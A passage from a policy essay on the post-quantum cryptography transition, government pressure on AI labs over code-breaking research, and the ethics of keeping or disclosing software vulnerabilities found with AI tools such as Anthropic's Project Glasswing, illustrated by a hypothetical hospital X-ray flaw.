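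DES users therefore had about fifteen years of protection against an attack they had never heard of. Designers of other ciphers in those years got no such help, and the attack broke several of their ciphers, including the Japanese cipher FEAL, from 1987. But the critics were right about the key. Removing 8 bits made it 256 times quicker to try every key, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

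In 1977, outsiders couldn't tell that the NSA had strengthened the tables in DES and weakened its key. The NSA's unexplained advice became harder to trust in 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden strongly suggested that the agency had planted a weakness in a standard method for generating random numbers. NIST then withdrew the method. The December advice is easier to check than DES was, because cryptographers outside the government helped design the recommended replacements and have studied them in public for years.

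### Why replacement takes years

Switching to a new method of key agreement is the easier half of the job. Browsers and large websites can add it in an update, and many already have a hybrid that combines an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method, so an attacker has to break both. The NSA used to advise against hybrids but now allows this one. Valsorda took this change as a sign of how much the agency wants people to hurry.

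Signatures are harder to replace, because a hospital scanner that accepts both old and new ones is no safer than before if an attacker can forge an old one. The hospital is protected only when the scanner rejects old signatures, which it can't do until every supplier of its software has switched. Some equipment checks signatures with a key that the manufacturer fixed in a chip, so the hospital would have to replace the hardware. The new signatures are also much longer, at least 2,420 bytes in NIST's main standard compared with 64 for P-256, and small devices may lack the memory for them.

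The companies that run the web's infrastructure set early dates. Google's Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the authorities that vouch for websites' identities on March 15, 2027. Cloudflare moved its target for a full switch from 2029 to 2027. Those announcements came the day after the government's warning, so some of the companies had probably heard something earlier. Chrome's announcement does not mention the discoveries, however.

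The government's deadlines are later. Matishak and Martin reported that in June President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which requires the most important systems to switch their key agreement by 2030 and their signatures by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. National security systems are on a separate timetable, with a deadline of January 1, 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). NIST has promised earlier dates for retiring the old methods. Soghoian warned that a rushed switch costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline.

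### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a simple test of whether an organisation is moving fast enough. He had quantum computers in mind, but it works for any attack. An organisation has a problem if

X + Y > Z

where X is how many years its data must stay secret, Y is how many years it needs to switch, and Z is how many years remain until someone can break the old method. The last message it sends under the old method goes out in year Y and must stay secret until year X + Y. If the method breaks before then, anyone who recorded that message can read it too soon.

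Suppose someone first breaks a 256-bit elliptic curve in January 2035. A foreign ministry gets a private briefing in January 2027 and starts replacing its encryption at once. A hospital sees only a vague public warning and has other things to pay for, so it doesn't start until the details come out in January 2029.

| | Ministry | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to switch | January 2027 | January 2029 |
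| Years to switch (Y) | 4 | 6 |
| Years data must stay secret (X) | 6 | 20 |
| X + Y | 10 | 26 |
| Years from start until the break (Z) | 8 | 6 |
| Data exposed while still secret | Sent from January 2029 to January 2031 | Sent from January 2015 to January 2035 |

The ministry exposes two years of messages, and would expose none if it could switch in two years instead of four. The hospital could expose twenty years of X-ray images, if somebody has been recording them. A warning in 2027 could not have protected the images it had already sent, but if it had started at the same time as the ministry, it would have finished in January 2033 and protected two more years of images. For an organisation that is already too late by Mosca's test, each further year of delay exposes another year of data.

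An eavesdropper might not bother decrypting the hospital's traffic. Computers usually pick new secret numbers for each connection, so an expensive attack may have to start again every time, and a spy would spend the money on the ministry first. But attacks tend to get cheaper, and traffic recorded now could be decrypted later.

For signatures, X usually doesn't matter, because an attacker can't forge one before the method breaks. The test becomes Y > Z. The hospital finishes just as the method breaks, so any delay would leave it open to forged updates.

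By this measure, the delay between Anthropic's discovery and the public warning did little direct harm. If the company knew in October, an organisation that began switching in December lost about two months, and few hospitals would have begun sooner anyway. The hospital's greater difficulty is not knowing Z. The officials and companies who have seen the attack can estimate it better, but the hospital must decide without their estimate whether to buy new scanners in 2027 or 2032.

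### Requests to stop looking

On November 30, The Information reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes him telling staff to "tread carefully" because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

*NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the agency had told laboratories to stop this work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused the research, according to a Reuters report cited in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). The NSA was also considering rules that could require security clearances for the research and give the agency a first look at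 findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* added that the rules might limit how commercial users could use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

The NSA responded on December 8 that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). An agency could ask for that without slowing AI in general, so the NSA's response does not refute the main claim.

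Such a request can work without a legal order because developers face the same pressure as in the voluntary model reviews. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to agree with part of the aim, since they said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption. But they defended their testing, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

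The case for a pause is reasonable, because the world can't replace its encryption every few months and someone could steal each new attack before users have moved to a safer method. But Chen's list of subjects to avoid included lattice problems, the basis of some of the methods that everyone is now supposed to adopt. If American laboratories stop testing those methods, hospitals could spend years moving to one with a weakness that a model would have found in 2027.

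Giving the NSA a first look is harder to justify as a way to protect the public. Its experts could help check a finding and judge how urgent it is, but they could also immediately use it on recorded traffic. Sending the finding to NIST on the same day would at least inform an agency with no interest in keeping it secret.

### The review of cryptography papers in the 1980s

The NSA tried something similar when academic cryptography was new. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then asked for a dialogue with researchers. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group, and in 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The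 agency could ask for changes, a committee with outside members could advise on disputes, and the author could refuse. Davida, who was a member of the group, dissented. He argued that such restraints were unnecessary and would harm research into protecting data.

Some researchers submitted their papers and others ignored the scheme. Academic cryptography still grew into a large international field, and the scheme had no power over people working abroad. Biham and Shamir, for example, were in Israel when they published the attack that the NSA and IBM had kept secret.

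A pause would be easier to arrange in 2026, because the strongest models belong to a handful of American companies rather than hundreds of professors. But it would be harder to maintain, because Chinese laboratories have no reason to join. Their downloadable models have trailed the leading ones by only months in hacking tests, though the gap in mathematics may be wider. A pause of half a year could give browsers and large websites time to move to new keys before anyone finds a more efficient attack. Keeping the research closed until every hospital scanner has switched would take a decade, and rival laboratories would probably find such an attack sooner.

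## Whether patching selectively can be justified

A pause in encryption research would at least give everyone time to move to a safer method. An agency that keeps the X-ray flaw secret gives the hospitals no such chance, because they don't know there is anything to fix, so it needs a different justification. An agency that fixes only government machines, a company that repairs some products first, and a company that hides what its update repairs also need a different justification.

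### Reasons to keep a flaw

The main reason for keeping a flaw secret is to gather intelligence. Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, gave the White House's case while he was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser. He wrote that reporting a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that could stop a terrorist attack or the theft of American inventions, or uncover worse flaws that hackers are already using. IPCO's *The Equities Process*, from the office of the judge who oversees Britain's spies, adds that such intelligence can help identify people who sexually exploit children. Daniel named no attack that a kept flaw had prevented, though he could hardly have done so without revealing the flaw. Uncovering worse flaws could matter to the hospitals. If one kept flaw lets the NSA watch a foreign hacking group, the agency may learn of several others that the group is using against American hospitals, and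 get those fixed.

Hacking can also take the place of something worse. In WGBH's *Microsoft President Urges Nuclear-Like Limits on Cyberweapons* (2017), Steve Grobman, the chief technology officer of the security company McAfee, said governments should stockpile some cyberweapons. He gave the example of a military that needs to disable a power plant during a war. Hackers might shut the plant for a night, whereas a bomb could kill its staff and leave a city dark for months. But this argument applies only when hacking replaces force, which most spying doesn't, and a government that can hack easily will probably do so in many cases where it would never have used force.

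Police face a similar choice between hacking and weakening everyone's security. In the early 2010s the FBI wanted a law requiring internet services to build in a way to wiretap their users. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2014) argued in *Lawful Hacking* that police with a court order should instead break into the suspect's device through an existing flaw. A built-in entrance weakens the service for every user, and other people may find it. In Greece, intruders used the wiretapping system inside a mobile phone network to listen to the prime minister's calls. By contrast, police who use the missing size check leave the X-ray program no weaker than it was before. This is a good argument for using flaws, but Bellovin and colleagues did not think it justified keeping flaws secret from the maker.

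A government may also argue that it owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners. Most people accept some version of this, since they expect their government to run hospitals for them and not for the whole world. But owing foreigners less does not mean owing them nothing. Companies differ from governments because they have customers, not citizens. Just after WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* to defend every customer "regardless of their nationality".

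Finally, rivals will not disclose flaws in return. Fortune (2016) reported that Dave Aitel and Matt Tait called a set of reforms that included disclosing every flaw after a short time "a mindbogglingly terrible idea". Ben Buchanan told ChinaTalk he doubted China would have given Mythos to defenders first if it had built the model. He is probably right, given China's two-day reporting rule. Rivals' secrecy makes intelligence about them more valuable, but it doesn't make an unpatched American hospital any safer. If Chinese hackers also know about the missing size check, a patch takes it away from them as well as from the NSA. If they are using some other flaw, the NSA's silence about this one does nothing to stop them.

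### The people left exposed

When the NSA keeps the X-ray flaw secret to protect Americans, it leaves American patients exposed. Anyone who defends this by appealing to the government's duties to its citizens therefore has to show that citizens gain more from the intelligence than they lose from the risk, and that it is fair to make these patients bear that risk.

None of the patients agreed to this risk. A defender of the practice can reply that voters often let their government take secret risks for them, and that the White House has published its rules for deciding which flaws to keep secret. That is a fair defense of the policy in general, though it would be stronger if voters could find out how many flaws the government keeps. It doesn't help foreign patients, who had no vote.

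The hospitals also rely on the government. A passer-by who notices that a hospital's back door doesn't lock may have only a weak duty to mention it, but a guard the hospital pays has a strong one. American taxpayers fund CISA to tell hospitals about dangerous flaws, and the NSA also publishes security advice. A hospital that follows all this advice has some reason to expect the government to warn it about a flaw that lets strangers into its computers. The hospital relies on the X-ray company too, but the company can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about.

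The agency might answer that it doesn't attack the hospitals and merely fails to warn them. Many people think that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, though strict consequentialists, who judge an act only by its results, see no difference. But an agency that writes a reliable exploit and then loses it to thieves, as the NSA did with EternalBlue, has done more than fail to warn.

Philosophers often test such cases with the doctrine of double effect. In its usual form, the doctrine permits causing harm as a side effect, but not as a means, if the good achieved is large enough and there is no less harmful way to achieve it. The NSA needs the foreign target's copy of the program to stay vulnerable, but it gains nothing from the hospitals' exposure, so the harm to them is a side effect. The doctrine therefore doesn't rule out the agency's conduct outright.

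AI has made it harder for an agency to show that it had no less harmful way into its target. According to the Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026), Anthropic used AI to search all of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 and got several dozen findings. An agency with that kind of tool may be able to find another way in. But that would also be a flaw, possibly in software that other people depend on.

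Bellovin and colleagues compared keeping a flaw to using a criminal as an informant. Police let the informant keep committing some crimes to catch someone worse, and American courts accept this. The comparison is weaker support for the NSA than it may seem, because an informant's handlers can set limits and end the arrangement if he goes too far, while the NSA has no control over a criminal who finds the X-ray flaw independently.

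Smith compared the theft of the NSA's exploits to the theft of Tomahawk missiles, and wanted governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. In one way his comparison is too mild, because an unreported flaw leaves hospitals open to attack even if the exploit is never stolen, which isn't true of a missile in storage. He also had an interest in directing attention to the NSA, since the flaw was in Microsoft's code, though Microsoft had patched it before WannaCry.

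### A flaw shared by hospitals and an army

Changing the facts of an invented case one at a time can show which of them a judgement depends on. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) uses invented dilemmas of this kind to help security researchers think about disclosure.

Suppose a hostile country's army also uses the X-ray program, on a network that carries orders to its troops. The NSA has found the missing size check and can read those orders without disturbing anyone's treatment. It wants to keep the flaw for a year. If attackers find the flaw in that time, they will break into one in every thousand exposed hospitals each day. The NSA will notice at once and tell the maker, and the attacks will stop when the patch arrives. The expected number of American hospitals attacked is then

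H = p × N × 0.001 × L

where p is the chance that attackers find the flaw during the year, N is the number of hospitals and L is the number of days the maker needs for a patch.

Suppose also that the equities board thinks the orders, which might give warning of an invasion, are worth risking attacks on 20 hospitals but no more.

| Chance attackers find it (p) | Hospitals (N) | Days to patch (L) | Expected attacks (H) | Verdict |
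|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,000 | 70 | 13 | Keep |
| 10% | 3,000 | 70 | 21 | Report |
| 44% | 3,000 | 70 | 92 | Report |
| 6% | 5,000 | 70 | 21 | Report |
| 6% | 3,000 | 120 | 22 | Report |
| 44% | 600 | 70 | 18 | Keep |
| 44% | 3,000 | 14 | 18 | Keep |

The 6% comes from Ablon and Bogart's yearly rate, and the 44% is what that rate becomes with ten times as much searching. If only one fact in the first row changes, the verdict switches to reporting the flaw when the chance of discovery passes 9.5%, the number of hospitals passes about 4,760, or the patch takes longer than 111 days. If searching has grown tenfold, the board should report the flaw unless very few hospitals use the program or the maker can repair it in about two weeks.

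A fast repair makes it safer to keep the flaw secret, because the agency can end the danger soon after it begins, provided it notices. Daniel's 2014 questions for agencies included how likely they were to know if someone else was exploiting a flaw. If criminals copied patient records for 100 days before anyone noticed, the number in the first row would rise from 13 hospitals to 31, and the board should report the flaw.

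Whether patching selectively can be justified also depends on the kind of flaw. An attack that spreads by itself, as WannaCry did, could reach 1,000 hospitals before anyone wrote a patch, so even a 6% chance would mean 60 expected attacks. Bailiwick Express reported that Ian Levy, then technical director of Britain's NCSC, said a flaw like WannaCry's would "almost certainly" be disclosed under the British process for this reason.

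The table counts only American hospitals. Suppose 6,000 hospitals in friendly and neutral countries also use the program. If the board counts them equally, the first row becomes 38 expected attacks and the verdict changes to "report". To keep the flaw secret, the board would have to give a foreign hospital less than about 30% of the weight of an American one. That is hard to justify for an ally whose patients face the same criminals.

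Reporting the flaw would also put patients at risk, because the patch would show attackers where the mistake was and 500 of the hospitals never install patches. If attackers exploit one published flaw in twenty, and then attack these hospitals at the same rate as before, reporting would lead to about seven expected attacks in the rest of the first year. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* quotes Levy as accepting only two reasons for keeping a flaw secret: an overriding intelligence case, or a risk that disclosure would make the product's users less safe. But the NSA would have to report the X-ray flaw eventually, so keeping it secret would mostly postpone the attacks on those 500 hospitals. It would prevent them only if the hospitals replaced the program first. AI search weakens the safety reason further. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a mathematical study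 of when to release AI models, notes that as the cost of searching approaches zero, attackers find a flaw whether or not anyone discloses it.

The limit of 20 hospitals is the hardest number in the example to justify. No formula can determine how many hospital attacks a warning of invasion is worth, and some people would say that no such number exists. But a board that keeps the flaw has accepted some limit, even if it never writes one down.

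The limit should also depend on how much the agency would lose by reporting the flaw. Suppose a year of reading the army's orders is worth 20 hospitals. If the NSA could find another way in within two weeks, it would lose only two weeks of orders, which are worth less than one hospital. It should then report the flaw even on the figures in the first row. If there is no other way into the army's network, the limit stays at 20.

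The agency that wants to keep the flaw also supplies many of the estimates. In the example, an honest disagreement about whether p is 6% or 10% decides the outcome, and nobody can measure p that precisely for a single flaw. The NSA's analysts can get the result they want without lying, by choosing the lower of two reasonable figures each time.

### Reporting a flaw and using it anyway

An agency can avoid much of this by reporting every flaw immediately and using it until the patch arrives. Bellovin and colleagues proposed this for police wiretaps in 2014. They thought police could rarely tell how dangerous a flaw was, because nobody has a full list of who uses a program. They called anything short of full and immediate reporting "simply inadequate". Under their rule, makers would get to repair more flaws as police used more of them.

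In the example, the NSA would have 70 days to read the army's orders, plus however long the army took to install the update. It would need about five flaws a year in software that the army uses to keep its access. That would have been hard in 2014, but an agency with a strong model might manage it.

The proposal has weaknesses. To show that police would have enough time to use a flaw after reporting it, Bellovin and colleagues cited research in which the average zero-day exploit lasted 312 days. That figure mostly measures how long attackers used flaws before anyone disclosed them, so it is poor evidence of how long makers take to patch a flaw after a report. An agency that is using a reported flaw also benefits if the maker is slow to patch it. Bellovin and colleagues mentioned persistent rumours that agencies had pressed companies to leave flaws unpatched, and called this a very dangerous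 path. The proposal also suits the NSA less well than the police. Police usually want access to one suspect for a few weeks, whereas the NSA may want to stay inside a foreign army's network for years without ever being discovered. Once the army reads about the flaw, it can search its old records for signs of the intrusion.

Immediate reporting therefore has a drawback for spying that it mostly doesn't have for police work. That drawback could justify leaving a flaw unreported in an exceptional case, but not routinely.

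### Protecting government machines alone

If an agency secretly patches the software in military hospitals but not in other hospitals, soldiers are safer and nobody else is directly worse off. Withholding the patch from military hospitals for the sake of fairness would therefore help no one.

An agency that protects its own machines must think somebody else might find the flaw, or it would have no reason to protect them. It then can't easily tell the equities board that civilian hospitals are in no danger. The fix also removes one of the government's own reasons to report the flaw. While military hospitals share the risk, the Defense Department has people on both sides of the argument, but once those hospitals are safe, only civilians still need the patch.

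Keeping the flaw secret would be easier to defend if only government laboratories used the X-ray program, because the government would then be putting its own systems at risk rather than those of people who had no part in the decision.

Fixing government machines first can be reasonable if it is an early step in fixing everyone's. If foreign hackers are already inside a military hospital's network through a flaw in its X-ray machines, the NSA should block them and tell the manufacturer about the flaw the same day, so that the company can start writing a patch for everyone else.

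### What makes an order of repair fair

A maker that repairs its products in stages plans to protect all its customers but can't do so on the same day, whereas an agency that keeps a flaw secret plans to leave people exposed for as long as the flaw is useful. The maker's customers can reasonably accept some delay, because any of them would face the same problem if they were in charge of the repair, but those who are last can ask why.

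Some differences in timing harm nobody. The X-ray company can repair the copy on its own servers immediately, because attackers can't compare the old and new versions of software they can't download. But they can compare versions of its desktop program. Suppose the desktop patch is ready on day 20 and the patch for old scanners on day 70, with 2,000 hospitals using the desktop program and 1,000 using the scanners. If the company releases the desktop patch on day 20, attackers can study it and attack the scanners. If it waits for the scanner patch, all 3,000 hospitals stay exposed for another 50 days to anyone who finds the flaw independently.

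If the yearly chance that someone finds the flaw is 44%, the chance over those 50 days is about 8%. Waiting therefore exposes 3,000 hospitals to an 8% risk, while releasing early exposes 1,000 to whatever risk the patch creates. By this rough count, early release is better only if attackers have less than about a 23% chance of turning the desktop patch into an attack on the scanners before day 70. Schneier (2026) warned in September that AI can now work out an exploit from a patch as soon as the maker publishes it. If so, the company should usually wait and release both patches together, unless attacks have already begun.

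Even when early release lowers the total risk, hospitals with old scanners bear more of it so that everyone else can be safer. The company owes them something in return, such as a private warning to take the scanners off the network or a rule for blocking malformed images. A fair repair schedule sets a date for the last customer's fix and includes some protection for that customer until then.

A maker should set the order of its patches by danger, not payment. A scanner in an emergency department should come before one in a research archive, and a component that many other products depend on should come before a product that stands alone. In interviews for *Practical Cybersecurity Ethics* (2023), an information security lead described how hard it was to choose between flaws that attackers were already using and flaws that affected the company's own assets. An organisation can put its own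 interests first when it makes that choice for its own network, but a maker has less excuse for doing so when it chooses for its customers.

Money already affects who waits for protection. *Private-response landscape*, a comparison sheet on a personal website, describes four private schemes for handling flaws, two of which protect members or subscribers before the public. A company that spends money to find a flaw and write a defence can reasonably charge for the work. Its case for selling early protection is weaker if it learned of the flaw under an embargo meant to protect everybody.

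Getting a patch first isn't always a benefit, because the patch may be faulty. The Internet Governance Project cited tests by Team Atlanta, a university and industry group, in which even the best AI system produced patches that were wrong about 20% of the time despite passing every automatic check. A faulty patch could stop a scanner in the middle of an operation, so a maker may have a good reason to try the patch on office computers first, even though the scanners matter more.

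The same questions arise earlier, when a developer decides who gets a model that finds flaws. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) uses the term "differential access" for arranging access to AI so that it favours defenders, and recommends taking account of defenders' different roles. That supports giving Microsoft and Apple early access to Mythos, since so many others depend on their repairs, but their access does not help fix the flaw in the X-ray program.

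Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, proposed setting aside part of Anthropic's $100 million in Glasswing credits for CISA or similar agencies to distribute to hospitals, water utilities and other operators that lack money and staff. He noted that most of these operators could not act quickly on what a model found. Some equipment, such as a pacemaker inside a patient, can't be updated quickly. For those systems he recommended backups and manual procedures. Giving a small hospital its fair share may therefore mean paying for a technician and a spare scanner, which usage credits don't cover.

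### Silent fixes

A company that ships a fix without describing it hopes that most customers will install it before attackers notice. This can work for a browser that updates itself within days. But it depends on attackers not analyzing the patch, which they can now use AI models to do. Hospitals that sort updates by urgency still can't tell that the fix is urgent, so they may install it late.

Keeping quiet about the repair to the X-ray program would probably mislead many hospitals and protect only a few. The maker could still leave out the technical details for a few weeks, as long as it said plainly that the update was urgent. Whether or not it keeps quiet at first, it should explain the repair later so that hospitals can check their records for a break-in.

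### The developer's share of the blame

Suppose Anthropic supplies a model to the NSA, and the NSA uses it to find the missing size check but keeps the flaw secret. Criminals find the same flaw independently and attack 200 hospitals. Without the model, the NSA would not have known about the flaw, and the criminals would have attacked anyway. Supplying the model therefore didn't cause the attacks, but gave the NSA a chance to prevent them that it didn't take.

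That excuses the developer less than it seems to. The developer could have let the X-ray company search its own program first, or told the company what the model could find. If it gave the NSA a head start, knowing that the agency keeps some flaws secret, it shares responsibility for the weeks in which only the agency could search the program. Its share would be larger if the criminals used an exploit written by the model and stolen from the NSA.

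What the developer knows also matters. A developer that sells access and sees nothing of the agency's work is roughly like a company that sells microscopes. But if its engineers sit beside the analysts and see the missing size check on the screen, the developer knows about a danger that the hospitals are unaware of. Secrecy laws may forbid the engineers to warn anyone, but the developer knew about those laws when it sent the engineers.

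Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued in May that spy agencies must have early access to frontier AI models. In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), he called the NSA the home of the government's "real computational brains" and said it needed the most capable hacking tools. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role in AI policy. The case for access is strong, since an agency that has never used such a model will struggle to defend military networks against one. But there are still the questions of what the agency should do with the flaws it finds and whether software makers should get the model at the same time.

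A developer is entitled to refuse to help with offensive hacking. People who refuse to take part in something they think is wrong don't usually have to prove that refusing will stop it, and a company can decline a customer without claiming to set national security policy. If another supplier would step in, refusal may achieve little for the hospitals and might deprive the NSA's defenders of a good tool, but that doesn't give the developer a duty to do the work.

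Attaching conditions would often do more good than refusing access. Besides requiring the agency to report flaws, the developer could insist that software makers get the model a month before the agency does. In May, according to Defense One, Nextgov/FCW reported that officials were circulating draft language about the government's right to use private technology without outside stipulations. If such language bound developers, they would have to supply the model without conditions or not supply it at all. They could still give software makers the model first, because that requires no promise from the agency.

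### Companies as equities boards

Buchanan, who advises Anthropic and has likened Project Glasswing to a private equities process, told ChinaTalk that the project was a "remarkable effort" to handle such choices responsibly. He expected the choices to be very hard for a company, as they are for a government. Michael Sulmeyer, the former Pentagon official, said he couldn't think of a better way to give defenders a chance at scale.

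Sulmeyer also proposed judging the project after six months by whether the participants had patched 10,000 or so serious flaws and made life harder for intruders. By early November, Anthropic knew of 629 patches in open-source software. Mosk's estimate implies that in the first six months the launch partners published about 2,800 more flaws than they otherwise would have. Together, these figures come to about a third of Sulmeyer's number, and many of those flaws weren't serious. The project did a good deal of work but fell well short, unless the other partners made thousands of repairs that nobody has counted.

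Critics object to who is deciding as well as to the results. Bruce Schneier and David Lie, writing on Schneier on Security, said Anthropic was deciding alone which critical systems get defended first, and that people with no say would suffer from its mistakes. They wanted independent audits, published figures on how well such models perform, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, including specialists in fields like medical devices. They didn't ask for a public release of Mythos. Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, wrote for the center that Anthropic was behaving like a regulator. She conceded that AI companies might not be seeking the authority, "but someone has to exercise it".

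Anthropic also does several jobs that different people used to do. The Internet Governance Project pointed out that in the older market for flaws, a researcher finds a flaw, a platform sorts the reports and the software's maker writes the patch. Anthropic finds flaws, coordinates their disclosure and controls who can use the model. It doesn't spy, but it wants customers, a good reputation and friendly relations with a government that likes to hear about flaws early. Any of these interests could affect whom it tells first about a flaw.

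For these reasons, a private board should have narrower powers than a public one. A private board must decide the order in which people hear about flaws, since it can't report thousands of them on the same day. But it should never keep a flaw secret for espionage. A government that does so can at least appeal to its duty to protect its citizens, and it answers to courts and voters, however imperfectly. A company has no such authority, even from its customers.

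Anthropic should also explain its decisions. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) criticizes the company for releasing too few details and in effect asking people to trust it. Anthropic has since published more figures on reports and patches, which partly answers the criticism, but the figures don't explain why one maker heard about a flaw before another. The company could publish its rules for deciding whom to tell first, and let an outside auditor compare them with the order in which it actually told makers.

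Liverton Security's *Project Glasswing and Cybersecurity* describes a longer-term proposal for an independent body, with members from government and industry, to govern large AI security projects. The body could hear from hospitals and small software makers before deciding which flaws to fix first, and could give the X-ray company a way to ask why it was still waiting. If it included the NSA, it would need a rule against passing unpatched flaws to the agency's hackers. It would also need funding from outside the companies and agencies whose decisions it reviewed.
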